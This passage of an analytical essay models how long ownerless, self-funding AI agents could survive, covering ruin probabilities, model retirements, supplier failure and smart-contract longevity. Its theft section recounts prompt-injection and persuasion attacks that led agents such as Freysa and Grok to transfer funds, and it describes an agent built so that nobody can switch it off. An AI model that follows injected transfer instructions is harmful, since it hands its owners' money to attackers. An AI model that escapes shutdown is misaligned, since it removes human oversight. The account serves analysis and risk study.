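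The evidence for the other half, that owners leave such niches alone, is weaker. The smallest trader in the Ethereum study still made about $200,000 in 19 months, easily enough to interest an owner. Tiny sales don't deter owners either. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) identified 402 million probable arbitrage trades on the exchange Binance, which made $31.2 million in total, or about 8 cents each. The niche on Base also stayed occupied after most of the September newcomers left, with 308 bots trading one of the two new tokens over the next five months.

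A niche that needs patience rather than speed might suit an ownerless agent better. Some Polymarket mispricings pay off only if the trader holds a complete set of bets until the event is over. Gebele and colleagues found that traders across the whole site who bought such sets made a total of $28,644 in about three years, or $26 a day. That would be enough to run 13 of the hourly agents budgeted earlier, if they had the capital and no competitors.

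Not needing a profit also gives an ownerless agent little advantage over an owner who runs many agents. If an owner spends an hour a month on one hourly agent and values that hour at $30, this adds $1 a day to the agent's cost of $1.92. A niche worth between $1.92 and $2.92 a day would then suit only an ownerless agent. But an owner who pays someone $3,000 a month to look after 1,000 agents adds only 10 cents a day to the cost of each. Hobbyists and companies seeking publicity will even run agents at a loss. The ownerless agent's advantage is largest in an unusual service with a handful of customers, which an owner could not run from a template alongside hundreds of others.

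An ownerless agent is more likely to keep such a niche than to win one. In the invented market, a newcomer needs $7 a day to justify its start-up cost, while an agent whose owner has walked away needs only the $5 it costs to run. But an agent that earns exactly $5 a day on average can't build up savings, so it could run out of money after a few bad weeks.

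## Reserves, runway and the chance of ruin

How many bad weeks an agent can survive depends on its savings. Its *runway* is how long those savings last. If its costs and income are steady,

runway = reserves ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

*I Was Born With $30 and a 25-Day Countdown* (solido, 2026) is a blog post by an agent whose sponsor had given it $30. The agent had no income and woke once an hour at a cost of $0.05, so it spent $1.20 a day and its money would last 25 days. It had started by waking every five minutes, which at the same price per wake-up would have cost $14.40 a day and used up the $30 in just over two days.

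This countdown may have been partly fictional. solido told a reader that its model was free and that it ran on a Mac, so it is unclear what the five cents paid for. It also could not accept money and was waiting for a human to put its first product on sale.

*can an ai agent pay for itself* describes a test that a developer in Poland ran with a real server. The agent got 21.5 USDC and the job of covering its own costs. In a month it entered 50 bounties (rewards for completing a task), came first in two of them and earned 1.11 USDC. The developer paid for the server, which cost an estimated $10 a day. If the agent had paid, it would have run out of money in just over two days. The developer said its earnings were 125 times too low, but on these figures the server cost about 270 times what the agent earned.

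Only money that the agent can spend counts as reserves. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a blockchain agent that pays a fixed charge every cycle and stops when its account falls below a "survival floor", so the money below the floor adds nothing to its runway. The runway also depends on the price of computing. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a crypto token for agents, points out that the same dollar balance buys different amounts of work at different times. Doubling an agent's costs halves its runway if it has no income, and shortens it by more than half if it has some.

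### When income comes in lumps

Many agents would earn nothing for weeks and then get paid for a job. Insurance mathematics describes this pattern with the *dual risk model*, in which costs are steady and gains are sudden, the reverse of an ordinary insurer's steady premiums and sudden claims. *A dual risk model with additive and proportional gains* (Boxma, Frostig and Palmowski, 2020) lists drug companies, oil companies and estate agents among the businesses the model can describe.

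The model needs four numbers:

- *W*, the agent's reserves
- *c*, its cost per day
- *a*, the average number of jobs per day, which arrive at random and independently of each other
- *m*, the average payment, where payments follow an exponential distribution (many small ones and a few large ones)

The average daily income is *a* × *m*. If this is more than *c*, the chance that the agent ever runs out of money is

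exp(−*kW*), with *k* = *a*/*c* − 1/*m*

Otherwise ruin is certain. *A State-Dependent Dual Risk Model* (Zhu, 2015) gives the general form of this result, for payments with any distribution. The derivation has three steps.

1. Money leaves the account steadily, so the balance passes through every level on its way down. To lose $200, the agent must first lose $100 and then lose another $100. Jobs arrive independently of the past, so the second loss is as likely as the first, and the chance of losing $200 is the square of the chance of losing $100. The same reasoning applies to any two amounts, and only an exponential function fits, so the chance of ruin must be exp(−*kW*) for some *k* that is zero or more.

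2. In a very short time *t*, costs lower the balance by *ct*, and a job arrives with probability *at*. The chance of ruin now must equal the average chance of ruin a moment later:

   exp(−*kW*) = (1 − *at*) × exp(−*k*(*W* − *ct*)) + *at* × average of exp(−*k*(*W* + payment))

   Dividing by exp(−*kW*) and ignoring terms in *t*² gives

   *ck* = *a* × (1 − average of exp(−*k* × payment))

3. For exponential payments, that average is 1/(1 + *km*). So *ck* = *akm*/(1 + *km*), which has two solutions: *k* = 0 and *k* = *a*/*c* − 1/*m*.

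The solution *k* = 0 means that ruin is certain. It applies when average income is no higher than costs, because the other solution is then not positive. If average income is higher than costs, the balance tends to grow and the agent has some chance of never running out of money, so the other solution applies.

An agent that costs $1 a day and gets one job every 40 days, paying $50 on average, earns $1.25 a day, 25% more than it spends. Its *k* is 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.005. Its chance of ruin is exp(−0.5), or 61%, if it starts with $100, and exp(−2.5), or 8%, if it starts with $500.

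The formula gives the chance of ever running out of money, but a persistent agent has to last only a year after its last support. The agent with $100 has about a 42% chance of running out in its first year. The agent with $500 can't run out in that time, because it could pay its costs for 500 days without any jobs. A sponsor could therefore create a persistent agent by giving it a year's costs at the start, if nothing else went wrong. For the hourly agent budgeted earlier, at $1.92 a day, that would be $701.

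If average income exceeds costs by a margin *g*, the formula simplifies to

chance of ruin = exp(−*g* × *W*/*m*)

The chance of ruin therefore depends on the profit margin and on the agent's reserve divided by its average payment. The table shows the chance of ruin for an average payment of $50.

| Income above costs | Reserves of $100 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
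| 10% | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 25% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The first row matters because an agent that exactly breaks even counts as self-funding under Qu and colleagues' definition, yet in this model it is certain to run out of money eventually, although that could take a very long time. Boxma and colleagues note that this is still true for other distributions of the gaps between jobs, as long as the gaps are independent. If the agent loses money on average, its average life is *W*/(*c* − *am*), the same as the runway with steady income.

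Agents that rely on large jobs need large reserves. With a 25% margin, an agent needs about 12 average payments in reserve to keep its chance of ruin to 5%. That is $599 if the average payment is $50, and $7,580 if it is $632.60, the mean price of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The same calculation gives 66 cents for the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents, which is far too low because the payments are not independent. One customer can make thousands of them and then leave, so it would be safer to treat everything a customer spends as a single payment.

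### What the model leaves out

Most importantly, the model leaves out changes in demand. Suppose the agent with $500 starts out earning $1.25 a day, but its income halves every six months, about as fast as the profit per conversion fell on Polymarket. Its income drops below its costs after 59 days and would total only $329 even if it ran forever. With average luck, it runs out of money after about 814 days, whereas its chance of lasting forever was 92% in the model with constant demand. Zhu says constant costs and arrivals suit a company whose finances change little from year to year, such as Coca-Cola, better than a fast-growing one such as Google. Demand for most agents' services is probably less stable than demand for Coca-Cola.

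An agent would also have trouble telling whether it was profitable. The one in the example earns an average of $456 a year from about nine jobs, with a standard deviation of $214. In more than a third of years, it would earn less than the $365 it spends, even if its market hadn't changed. An agent whose market was disappearing could mistake the decline for bad luck until it had spent most of its reserves.

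The model also assumes that costs never change and ignores deaths unrelated to money, both of which make it too optimistic. It could be too pessimistic for an agent whose gains grow with its balance. Boxma and colleagues show that ruin is never certain if every gain includes a fixed percentage of the current balance. A trading agent might have gains like this, but it would have proportional losses too.

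### Spending less as money runs down

An agent can extend its runway by spending less. Automaton, the agent template described earlier, does this automatically. According to Conway Research, its software puts each agent in one of four "survival tiers" based on its credit balance.

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a frontier model and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
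| Critical | Uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because its balance is zero |

Such throttling makes the current balance last longer if no new money comes in. But a cheaper model may fail at more jobs, and an agent that wakes less often may miss some. In the formula, *k* depends on *a*/*c*, the number of jobs per dollar spent, so throttling lowers the chance of ruin only if it cuts costs by a larger percentage than it cuts jobs. The table shows what could happen if the agent with $100 halved its costs and the average payment stayed at $50.

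| | Daily cost | Days between jobs | Average daily income | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No throttling | $1.00 | 40 | $1.25 | 61% |
| Loses a fifth of its jobs | $0.50 | 50 | $1.00 | 14% |
| Loses half of its jobs | $0.50 | 80 | $0.63 | 61% |
| Loses four fifths of its jobs | $0.50 | 200 | $0.25 | 100%, after 400 days on average |

In the third row, everything happens at half speed. The agent is just as likely to run out of money as before, but takes twice as long. Zhu proved that this holds even if costs vary with the balance, as long as jobs arrive in proportion to costs. In the last row, throttling makes a profitable agent certain to fail.

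How much an agent can save depends on its fixed costs. An all-day agent that gave up a frontier model and so cut its costs by 90% would be safer even if it lost most of its jobs. The hourly agent spends most of its money on hosting, so waking every two hours instead would save it only 19%, and it would be much worse off if it lost half its jobs as a result. The fixed daily charge in Zhang and Shang's simulation also limited savings. An agent that made no model calls would have lasted nearly 13 days on its starting balance, compared with about eight at the usual rate of use.

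An agent with no income, like solido, loses nothing by throttling. Waking one-twelfth as often gave solido more time to find a customer, but otherwise only delayed running out of money.

Under Automaton's tiers, the agent also starts saving late. Suppose the cheap mode is the one in the second row, where the agent loses only a fifth of its jobs. An agent that starts with $100 and always uses this mode has a 14% chance of ruin. If it uses the mode only when its balance is below $50, the chance rises to 46%, according to Zhu's formula for costs and jobs that vary with the balance. If jobs pay the same in both modes, the agent is safest using whichever mode wins more jobs per dollar, whatever its balance. Starting with a frontier model makes sense mainly if it brings in better-paid work.

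The most extreme way to save money is dormancy. An agent that shuts down completely between jobs pays only to store its code, memory and keys. If its daily cost is close to zero, *k* becomes very large and the agent can wait years for its next job. But a server that is switched off can't receive a request, so the agent needs a host that will keep its files and start it when a customer pays. If nobody pays, it may never run again. Dormancy also suits only work that can wait.

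### Living on investment returns

An agent with enough money would not need customers. If its investments earn a real return *r* (the return after inflation), it can pay its costs indefinitely from an endowment of

endowment = yearly cost ÷ *r*

| Daily cost | Endowment at 4% | Endowment at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9,125 | $36,500 |
| $1.92 (hourly agent) | $17,520 | $70,080 |
| $5.81 (all-day agent, cheap model) | $53,016 | $212,065 |
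| $30 | $273,750 | $1,095,000 |
| $59.48 (all-day agent, Opus 5.5) | $542,755 | $2,171,020 |

At a 4% return, the $50,000 that Marc Andreessen sent to Truth Terminal would have been enough to fund the hourly agent almost three times over. An agent that has to last only a few decades needs less. Half the endowment lasts about 17 years, and even with no real return, $9,125 would pay for 25 years at $1 a day. The endowment can also be smaller if computing gets cheaper. At a 4% return, an agent whose total costs were $365 in the first year and fell by 10% every year would need only $2,607.

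An ownerless agent can't easily open a brokerage account, but it can lend stablecoins through a smart contract. Chainlink's *Agent Treasury* describes a hackathon project in which an agent deposits USDC with Aave, an automated lending service, earns interest on it and borrows against it to pay its bills. The owner has to approve each spending plan, so the agent isn't ownerless. Borrowing isn't income, and borrowing USDC normally costs more than depositing the same amount earns, because Aave pays depositors out of the interest that borrowers pay. The agent can safely spend the interest on its deposit, but if it borrows more than that, its debt grows. The interest rate also varies and isn't adjusted for inflation. With inflation at 3%, a 4% rate is a real return of about 1%.

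### The danger of volatile reserves

Many crypto tokens could earn more than a stablecoin, but their prices fluctuate much more. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov (2015), in *In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous*, add this risk to the dual model. They assume that the price follows the standard model of a risky asset, with an average return *r* and a volatility *s*, which measures how widely the yearly return varies. They prove that ruin is certain if

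*r* ≤ *s*²/2

This is true however much the agent has saved and however profitable its work is, because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. If a token falls by 50% and then rises by 50%, it is worth only 75% of its original price. The long-run growth rate of the investment is therefore *r* − *s*²/2, not *r*. If this is zero or negative, the reserves will eventually be small enough for a gap between jobs to use them up. A token with 80% volatility would need an average return of more than 32% a year to avoid this.

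If the return is high enough, ruin is no longer certain, but extra reserves reduce the chance of it much less than they would if held in cash. For large reserves, the chance of ruin is proportional to *W*^(−*b*), where *b* = 2*r*/*s*² − 1. If *b* is 1, doubling the reserves halves the chance of ruin, whereas in the cash model it squares that chance, reducing 8% to less than 1%. *On Integral Equations in the Ruin Theory with Risky Investments* (Antipov and Kabanov, 2026) extends the result to income that arrives as a huge number of tiny payments, so an agent can't avoid this risk by selling cheap calls instead of large jobs.

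Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov's proof also includes an exact formula for the chance of ruin of an endowed agent with no other income. This chance is the probability that a gamma-distributed random number with shape *b* is below 2*C*/(*s*²*W*), where *C* is the agent's yearly cost. The table applies the formula to an agent that spends $1 a day and earns an average real return of 4%.

| Endowment | No volatility | 10% volatility | 20% volatility | 28.3% or more |
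|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,125 | 0% | 69% | 86% | 100% |
| $18,250 | 0% | 11% | 63% | 100% |
| $91,250 | 0% | under 0.01% | 18% | 100% |

An endowment just large enough to last forever with a steady return is therefore unlikely to do so with a volatile one, although it may still last for decades. An agent can reduce the risk by putting only part of its money in the volatile asset. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov show that this share must be below 2*r*/*s*² to avoid certain ruin. For a token with an average return of 10% and volatility of 80%, the limit is 31%. An agent that holds a crypto token it issued itself also pushes the price down when it sells the token to pay its bills.

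### Costanza

Costanza, an agent that Andrew Russell released in May 2026, uses several of these ideas. Russell described it in *Show HN* under the username aruss. A smart contract on the Base blockchain holds the agent's money, and the agent has no server of its own. Each period, the contract offers a bounty to anyone who runs the agent's model, Hermes 4 70B, on protected hardware and returns the output with a proof that they ran it correctly. The contract checks the proof, carries out the action the model chose and pays the bounty. The agent can donate money to charity, invest it, change the commission it offers for referrals, or do nothing. Russell says it has no operator and that even he can't turn it off.

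Under this design, the agent is normally dormant. It spends nothing between runs, so its runway is the number of bounties it can pay, and running less often extends its life. The contract sets the bounty by a reverse auction, in which the lowest bidder wins, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the run. At November's GPU rents, ten minutes on two H100s, which have enough memory for a model of this size, would cost about $1, before the bidder's profit and blockchain fees. At $1 a run and a 4% real return, Costanza would need an endowment of $9,125 to run daily, or about $1,300 to run weekly. As long as it uses the same model, its costs will depend on GPU rents, which rose in 2026, rather than on the falling price of text tokens.

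Costanza's chance of ruin depends heavily on its choices, because it can give away the money it needs for future runs. It also accepts donations in ether, Ethereum's volatile currency. If it keeps them in ether and the price halves, it can afford only half as many runs.

If Costanza's treasury can no longer pay for a run, nobody has a reason to run the model, but the contract stays on the blockchain and a new donation could restart the agent. Russell invites people to donate to keep it going. Donors are sponsors, so Costanza is self-funding only if its investment returns cover the bounties. It would count as a persistent agent only if it were still acting a year after the last donation. It could also stop with money still in its treasury if nobody bid to run it.

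## How agents die with money in the bank

An agent can stop while it still has money because a company retires its model, its host closes or an update breaks its code. An owner would usually restart it, but an ownerless agent has nobody to do that, so it will probably never run again, even if it is only dormant.

### Competing risks

An agent dies of whichever cause strikes first, a situation that statisticians call *competing risks*. Each cause has a *hazard rate*, the chance that an agent alive now dies of it in the next unit of time. If the causes are independent, their hazard rates add. If the total, *h*, stays constant, the share of agents still alive after *t* years is

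exp(−*ht*)

In an invented example, agents fail through insolvency at a rate of 50% a year, through lost services at 40% and through theft at 20%. These are continuous rates, which apply at every moment to the agents still alive, so a rate of 50% a year (about 0.14% a day) would on its own kill 39% of the agents in a year rather than half. The three rates sum to 1.1, and exp(−1.1) is 0.33, so about 33 of every 100 agents would survive the first year. About 30 would run out of money, 24 would lose a service they needed and 12 would have their money stolen.

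| Cause removed | Total hazard per year | Alive after 1 year | Alive after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 33% | 4% |
| Theft | 0.9 | 41% | 7% |
| Lost services | 0.7 | 50% | 12% |
| Insolvency | 0.6 | 55% | 17% |

In this example, an agent that could never run out of money would still have a 45% chance of dying within a year.

In practice, hazards change over time and affect one another. A model's retirement date is fixed in advance, so an agent that can't switch models faces almost no risk from it until that day and then certain failure. An agent's balance also affects its other risks, since an agent short of money may put off a repair and one with a large balance attracts thieves.

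### Retired models

AI companies withdraw old models to free capacity for new ones. Once a model is withdrawn, any request to it returns an error. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can also withdraw models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

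The table counts each model's life from the date in its name, which is roughly its release date.

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown date | Notice | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 days | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
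| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days | 15 months |
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| o3 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |

To count as persistent, an agent has to last a year without a sponsor, so most agents that depend on one of these companies would have to change models at least once. Anthropic says it will retire Claude Opus 5.5 no sooner than September 22, 2027. An agent that lost its sponsor on December 5, 2026 and could use only that model could count on 291 days of service.

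A provider may also give less notice than it promises. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, half of what it promises for generally available models, and a poster on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Switching models can also take more than changing a name in a settings file. Many programs send a "temperature" setting, which controls how much a model varies its answers. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set it to anything but the default, and the version of the company's interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects the setting altogether. An agent that switched from Opus 4.5 to the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, without changing its temperature setting could therefore get only errors.

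Providers sometimes close a service without offering a replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in March 2026 the company gave six months' notice that it would close its video-generation service and named no substitute. An agent that sold videos made with that service would have needed another supplier or another product.

Hosts of open-weight models can give even less warning. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice, and Databricks gives 30 or 90. But an agent can often buy the same open-weight model elsewhere, so losing one host may be only an inconvenience. Once a developer has withdrawn a closed model everywhere, no other company can offer it.

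### Dependence on one supplier

The companies that run agents can close too. Nico reported in *Another Agent Down* the shutdown of Relay.app, a start-up that automated office tasks with AI. Large companies also drop products. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, on November 30.

Automaton is unusually exposed to this risk. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* compares its code, which anyone may copy and modify, to a robot's body, and Conway's closed services to the body's vital systems. Conway runs the virtual machines, and its server passes each request to the model's developer using Conway's own access keys. Conway also controls the accounting and payment checks. If Conway closed, a copy of Automaton would lose its host and its access to the model on the same day, however much money it had in its wallet.

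Conway buys inference from companies that retire models, so an agent that relies on Conway faces that risk as well as the risk that Conway itself fails. The code is open, so somebody could adapt it to other services, but OKX judged Conway's side extremely difficult to replicate. An ownerless copy would have to adapt the code itself while it still had access to a model.

A shared supplier also makes the number of survivors much less predictable. Suppose the 40% hazard from lost services in the earlier example is entirely the risk that one company closes, and all 100 agents depend on it. The company has a 67% chance of surviving the year, in which case about 50 agents survive too, and a 33% chance of closing, in which case none do. The average is still 33 survivors, but the actual number is unlikely to be close to that.

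### Suspensions and the law

A platform can end an agent by closing its account, depending on which account it is. When publishing sites suspended samiopenlife, the agent lost places to sell but kept running. If the company hosting an agent suspends its account, the agent stops at once. Bans can come quickly. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash recalled helping a friend set up OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. LinkedIn banned the friend the next day, though pashpashpash doesn't establish that the agent was the reason.

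The law mostly acts on agents through people and companies. Qu and colleagues note that courts attribute harm done by AI software to its developers, deployers or operators. They cite a Florida judge who in 2025 let a product liability case against a chatbot's developers proceed. If an agent has no operator, claimants and regulators will probably turn to its host, its payment services and whoever launched it. A host that fears liability has a strong reason to switch the agent off.

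Qu and colleagues also discuss giving such agents a limited legal personality, so that people could sue them, courts could fine or restrain them, and the law could require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They worry that developers would use full personhood to avoid liability, and prefer rules that let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while people who enable or profit from the agent remain liable. Insurance would raise an agent's burn rate. A freeze would be worse, because it could stop a profitable agent overnight and there would be nobody to contest the order.

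### Broken code, lost keys and lost memory

Some agents fail because of faults in their own code. *RIP AI Vending Machine (2026-2026)* (2026), an obituary written by the agent that ran the project, describes a virtual shop that lasted three weeks and broke because a half-finished rewrite had left one part of the program expecting different inputs from those the rest supplied. A programmer could probably have fixed this ordinary fault in minutes, but the agent retired the shop instead.

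An agent can also fail to restart. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problem reports from software projects for agents that use blockchains, and 72 of them (19%) concerned installation or start-up. In one case, the installer could no longer download the version of a component it required. A dormant agent whose files are intact might therefore fail to start a year later because the software it relies on has changed.

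Another 33 reports concerned credentials and signatures. In one, a service refused a program even though its owner had set up the access keys. A person can replace an access key by logging in to the service, but nobody can replace a wallet's private key. A disk failure can therefore end an agent that kept only one copy of that key.

Lobstar Wilde, an agent that pashpashpash launched in February 2026 with $50,000, nearly died with plenty of money. Strangers created a crypto token in its name, gave the agent 5% of the supply and directed trading fees to its wallet. It then went silent for more than six hours because a message in its history contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The agent sent its history with every request, so the provider rejected every request before the model could read it. A newer version of OpenClaw had apparently fixed the bug, but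 pashpashpash hadn't installed it.

He restarted the agent in a new session, which erased everything it had not written to a file. The agent reread old conversations and recovered its habits, including giving small sums to people who begged online, but it did not learn that it already held 52 million of the tokens. When it bought about $300 worth for one of these people, it mistook its whole balance for the purchase and sent all of it, worth about $450,000 on paper. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold the tokens for around $40,000. The agent survived this mistake, and its wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day. Without an operator to restart it, the 200-character limit would probably have stopped it permanently.

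Memory can also fail gradually. Qu and colleagues point out that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early error can spread through later work. ExoBrain (2026) describes one remedy, which is to end each session before its quality declines and start a new one from saved notes. The new session depends on the quality of those notes, and poor notes caused Lobstar Wilde's failure.

### Theft

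A thief can take an agent's money by breaking into the systems around it or by persuading the agent to hand the money over.

In November 2024, the makers of Freysa, a persuasion contest, put a prize under an AI agent's control and charged people for each message they sent it. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported that one of the 195 players won after they had made 482 attempts between them. Willison wrote in *0xfreysa/agent* that the price per message had reached $444.36 by then, and that anyone could inspect the agent's code and instructions.

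A low failure rate gives limited protection to an agent that anyone can message, especially one that charges cents per message rather than hundreds of dollars. In this game, one of the players' 482 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 1 in 482 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success in 482 attempts. The true odds probably changed as the game went on, because players could learn from each other.

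AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ether in March 2025, worth about $106,200 according to AI Incident Database's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025). The thief got into its control panel and queued two instructions to transfer money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) described this as malicious prompting, while the maintainer said nobody had manipulated the AI. Both descriptions fit, since the agent followed the thief's instructions but received them through a trusted channel.

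The largest of these thefts came in May 2026. Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions for users of X, had automatically created a wallet for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker manipulated Grok into ordering a transfer of three billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) put the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reported that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. To prevent such attacks, Bankr had once blocked instructions from Grok, but it dropped the block when it rewrote its software.

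We can't estimate a theft rate from these cases, because a $50 theft probably wouldn't make the news and nobody knows how many agents hold large sums. The cases do suggest a trade-off, in which larger reserves protect an agent from bad months but make it a more attractive target for thieves. If the theft rate were 20% a year, a number made up for illustration, an agent with an endowment meant to last forever would lose it after five years on average.

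Missing safeguards were also the most common problem in Jin and colleagues' sample, accounting for 118 of the 377 reports. Projects often responded to authorisation faults by adding a step that asks for permission or confirmation, but an ownerless agent has no person to ask. Conway Research tells each Automaton that "Obedience to strangers is not a virtue". This may help, but it is only an instruction to the model and doesn't block transfers.

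### Whether an agent can be its own operator

People limited the damage in most of these cases. AIXBT's maintainer moved it to new servers, replaced its keys and reported the thief's addresses to crypto exchanges, according to The Shib Daily's *Hacker Steals 55 ETH by Exploiting AI Crypto Bot Dashboard* (2025). Bankr said it had recovered 80% of the stolen DRB. A group representing the token's community said the thief offered to return that share only after its members had obtained his personal details. Routine upkeep needs people too. Before Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the automation company Make warned customers that their workflows would fail unless they replaced the models themselves (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*).

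Human maintainers leave some faults unfixed. Jin and colleagues found that only 54.5% of the problem reports received a substantive response, and 78 of the 376 they could trace received no visible response. An ownerless agent that relied on this software would inherit those faults.

A capable agent could do much of the upkeep itself. OpenAI's interface can give programs a model's shutdown date, and both companies name replacements for most retired models. Adapting a few lines of code to a new model is a much smaller job than some that agents have already done with little human guidance. Qu and colleagues cite agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

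Timing is harder because the agent relies on its model to make repairs, so it can't fix a fault that cuts off the model. Lobstar Wilde could not diagnose its own crash, and an agent that learns from an error message that its model has been retired has learned too late, unless another program can switch the model. The agent also has to get nearly every repair right. If 12 events a year each threatened to stop it, and it handled each one correctly 95% of the time, its chance of surviving all 12 would be 54%. At 99%, it would be 89%.

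There is little evidence from long unattended runs. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little to show that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and warned that agents can lose abilities when they modify themselves. Models have improved since then, but Andon Labs' year-long vending simulation doesn't test whether an agent can maintain its own software, and none of the real-money trials tested whether an agent could handle a model's retirement without human help.

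Agents will probably learn to handle retirements with published dates well before they can handle sudden crashes, thefts and suspensions. An agent could write to an exchange about stolen money, as AIXBT's maintainer did, but it is unclear whether the exchange would act on a complaint from a program that nobody owns.

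## What abandoned smart contracts show about ownerless software

Ownerless AI agents are too new to have a record of how long they last, but smart contracts have one. People have put tens of millions of them on Ethereum since 2015, and the blockchain records every transaction that used them. Unlike an agent, a contract doesn't have to pay for its own computation, so its history is good evidence about demand and neglect but little help in judging whether an agent can cover its costs.

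### Why a contract outlives its maker

Whoever deploys a contract pays a fee to put its code on the blockchain, and nobody pays rent after that. Ethernal, a blockchain software company, describes the rule as "you pay once to create state and nothing to keep it". *State* is everything the network currently stores, including balances, code and the contracts' data. The people who run Ethereum's computers pay to store it. An unused contract costs its maker nothing more, and ten years later it will still run the same way for anyone who pays the fee to call it.

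An abandoned contract is also hard to remove. A contract could once delete itself if its code included the right instruction, but since 2024 this has worked only within the transaction that created the contract, according to *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (Jin, Liu and Monperrus, 2025). The paper counts 41.2 million contracts that nobody had destroyed by the end of 2024. Many of these are dormant, but a single transaction could restart them.

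Ethereum may not always store abandoned contracts for free. *The Future of Ethereum's State* (Ng and Pérez, 2025) reports that nobody has touched roughly 80% of the state for more than a year. It discusses removing inactive data from the set that every computer on the network holds, and letting people restore it by proving that it once existed. If Ethereum adopted this proposal, an abandoned contract would need somebody to restore it.

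A busy contract can hold millions of old balances that nobody moves, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of contracts are abandoned. *Analysis of Etherscan's labeled smart contracts* cites an estimate that contracts nobody had accessed for 12 months held only about 20% of all stored data entries. Among roughly a million contracts that the website Etherscan had labelled, which are presumably better known, the share was about 7%.

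### How little use most contracts get

Three studies of Ethereum define inactivity in different ways. *An exploratory study of smart contracts in the Ethereum blockchain platform* (Oliva, Hassan and Jiang, 2020) covers only contracts that users created directly. *Not All State is Equal* also includes contracts created by other contracts. The newest, *The Anatomy of Ethereum's State Access*, measures recent use but counts contracts together with people's own accounts.

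| Study | Data up to | What counts as inactive | Share inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva and colleagues | September 2018 | No transaction received since creation | 67.5% of 1.9 million contracts |
| *Not All State is Equal* | May 2025 | No use outside a single block | 55.2% of 50.1 million contracts |
| *The Anatomy of Ethereum's State Access* | Spring 2026 | No use in the past 365 days | 74% of accounts, on average since late 2022 |

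These figures don't quite measure the rate of abandonment. A trader may create a contract, use it and finish with it in one transaction, and the second study counts that contract as inactive even though it did its job. A few mass producers also dominate the data. Ten pieces of code account for 51% of the contracts in that study, and Jin, Liu and Monperrus found that 11 deployers had created half of all the contracts still alive. Contracts whose code nobody else had copied stayed in use for 4.1 months on average, about twice as long as those built from shared templates.

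A small fraction of contracts gets most of the use. In Oliva and colleagues' data, 0.05% of contracts, or about 950, received 80% of the transactions. Only 8% of these were inactive, which the study defined as going more than 96 days without a transaction. In the newest data, the top 1% of accounts received 86% of a year's accesses, led by block builders and the stablecoins USDC and USDT. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) found that activity on Base, where many x402 payments settle, was even more concentrated in 2025. Many agent registrations are similarly neglected. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that 53% of those on Ethereum never got a link to a file describing the agent.

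### A rough survival curve

*Not All State is Equal* measures each contract's *activity span*, the time between its first and last use. Its published percentiles give three points on a survival curve, and the one-year figure below is an estimate interpolated between two of them.

| Activity lasted longer than | Share of all contracts | Share of those used beyond one block |
|---|---|---|
| One block (12 seconds) | 44.8% | 100% |
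| 4.5 months | 25% | 56% |
| 1 year (estimated) | 13% | 28% |
| 1.85 years | 5% | 11% |

The median span of all contracts is zero, because more than half were active in only one block. For the rest, the half-life is between five and six months. The estimates assume that contracts fall out of use at a constant rate from the age of 4.5 months to 1.85 years. Without that assumption, the share still in use after one year could be anywhere from 5% to 25% of all contracts.

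The rate at which contracts are abandoned falls with age. Among contracts used beyond one block, the half-life is about 5.2 months at first and 7.7 months later. This fits Hopenhayn's finding that the newest firms are the most likely to fail, although a mix of short-lived and long-lived contracts would produce the same pattern.

Some contracts were too new to have a long span, but at least half of those in every size group were about two years old or more, so correcting for age could at most double the 5% in the last row. The old contract's span also looks short when a team upgrades by moving to a new address. Spans can also overstate use, because two stray uses a year apart give a contract a one-year span. Many contracts had makers who promoted and supported them for at least part of the time, so truly ownerless ones may have lost their users sooner.

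### Dead markets and dead code

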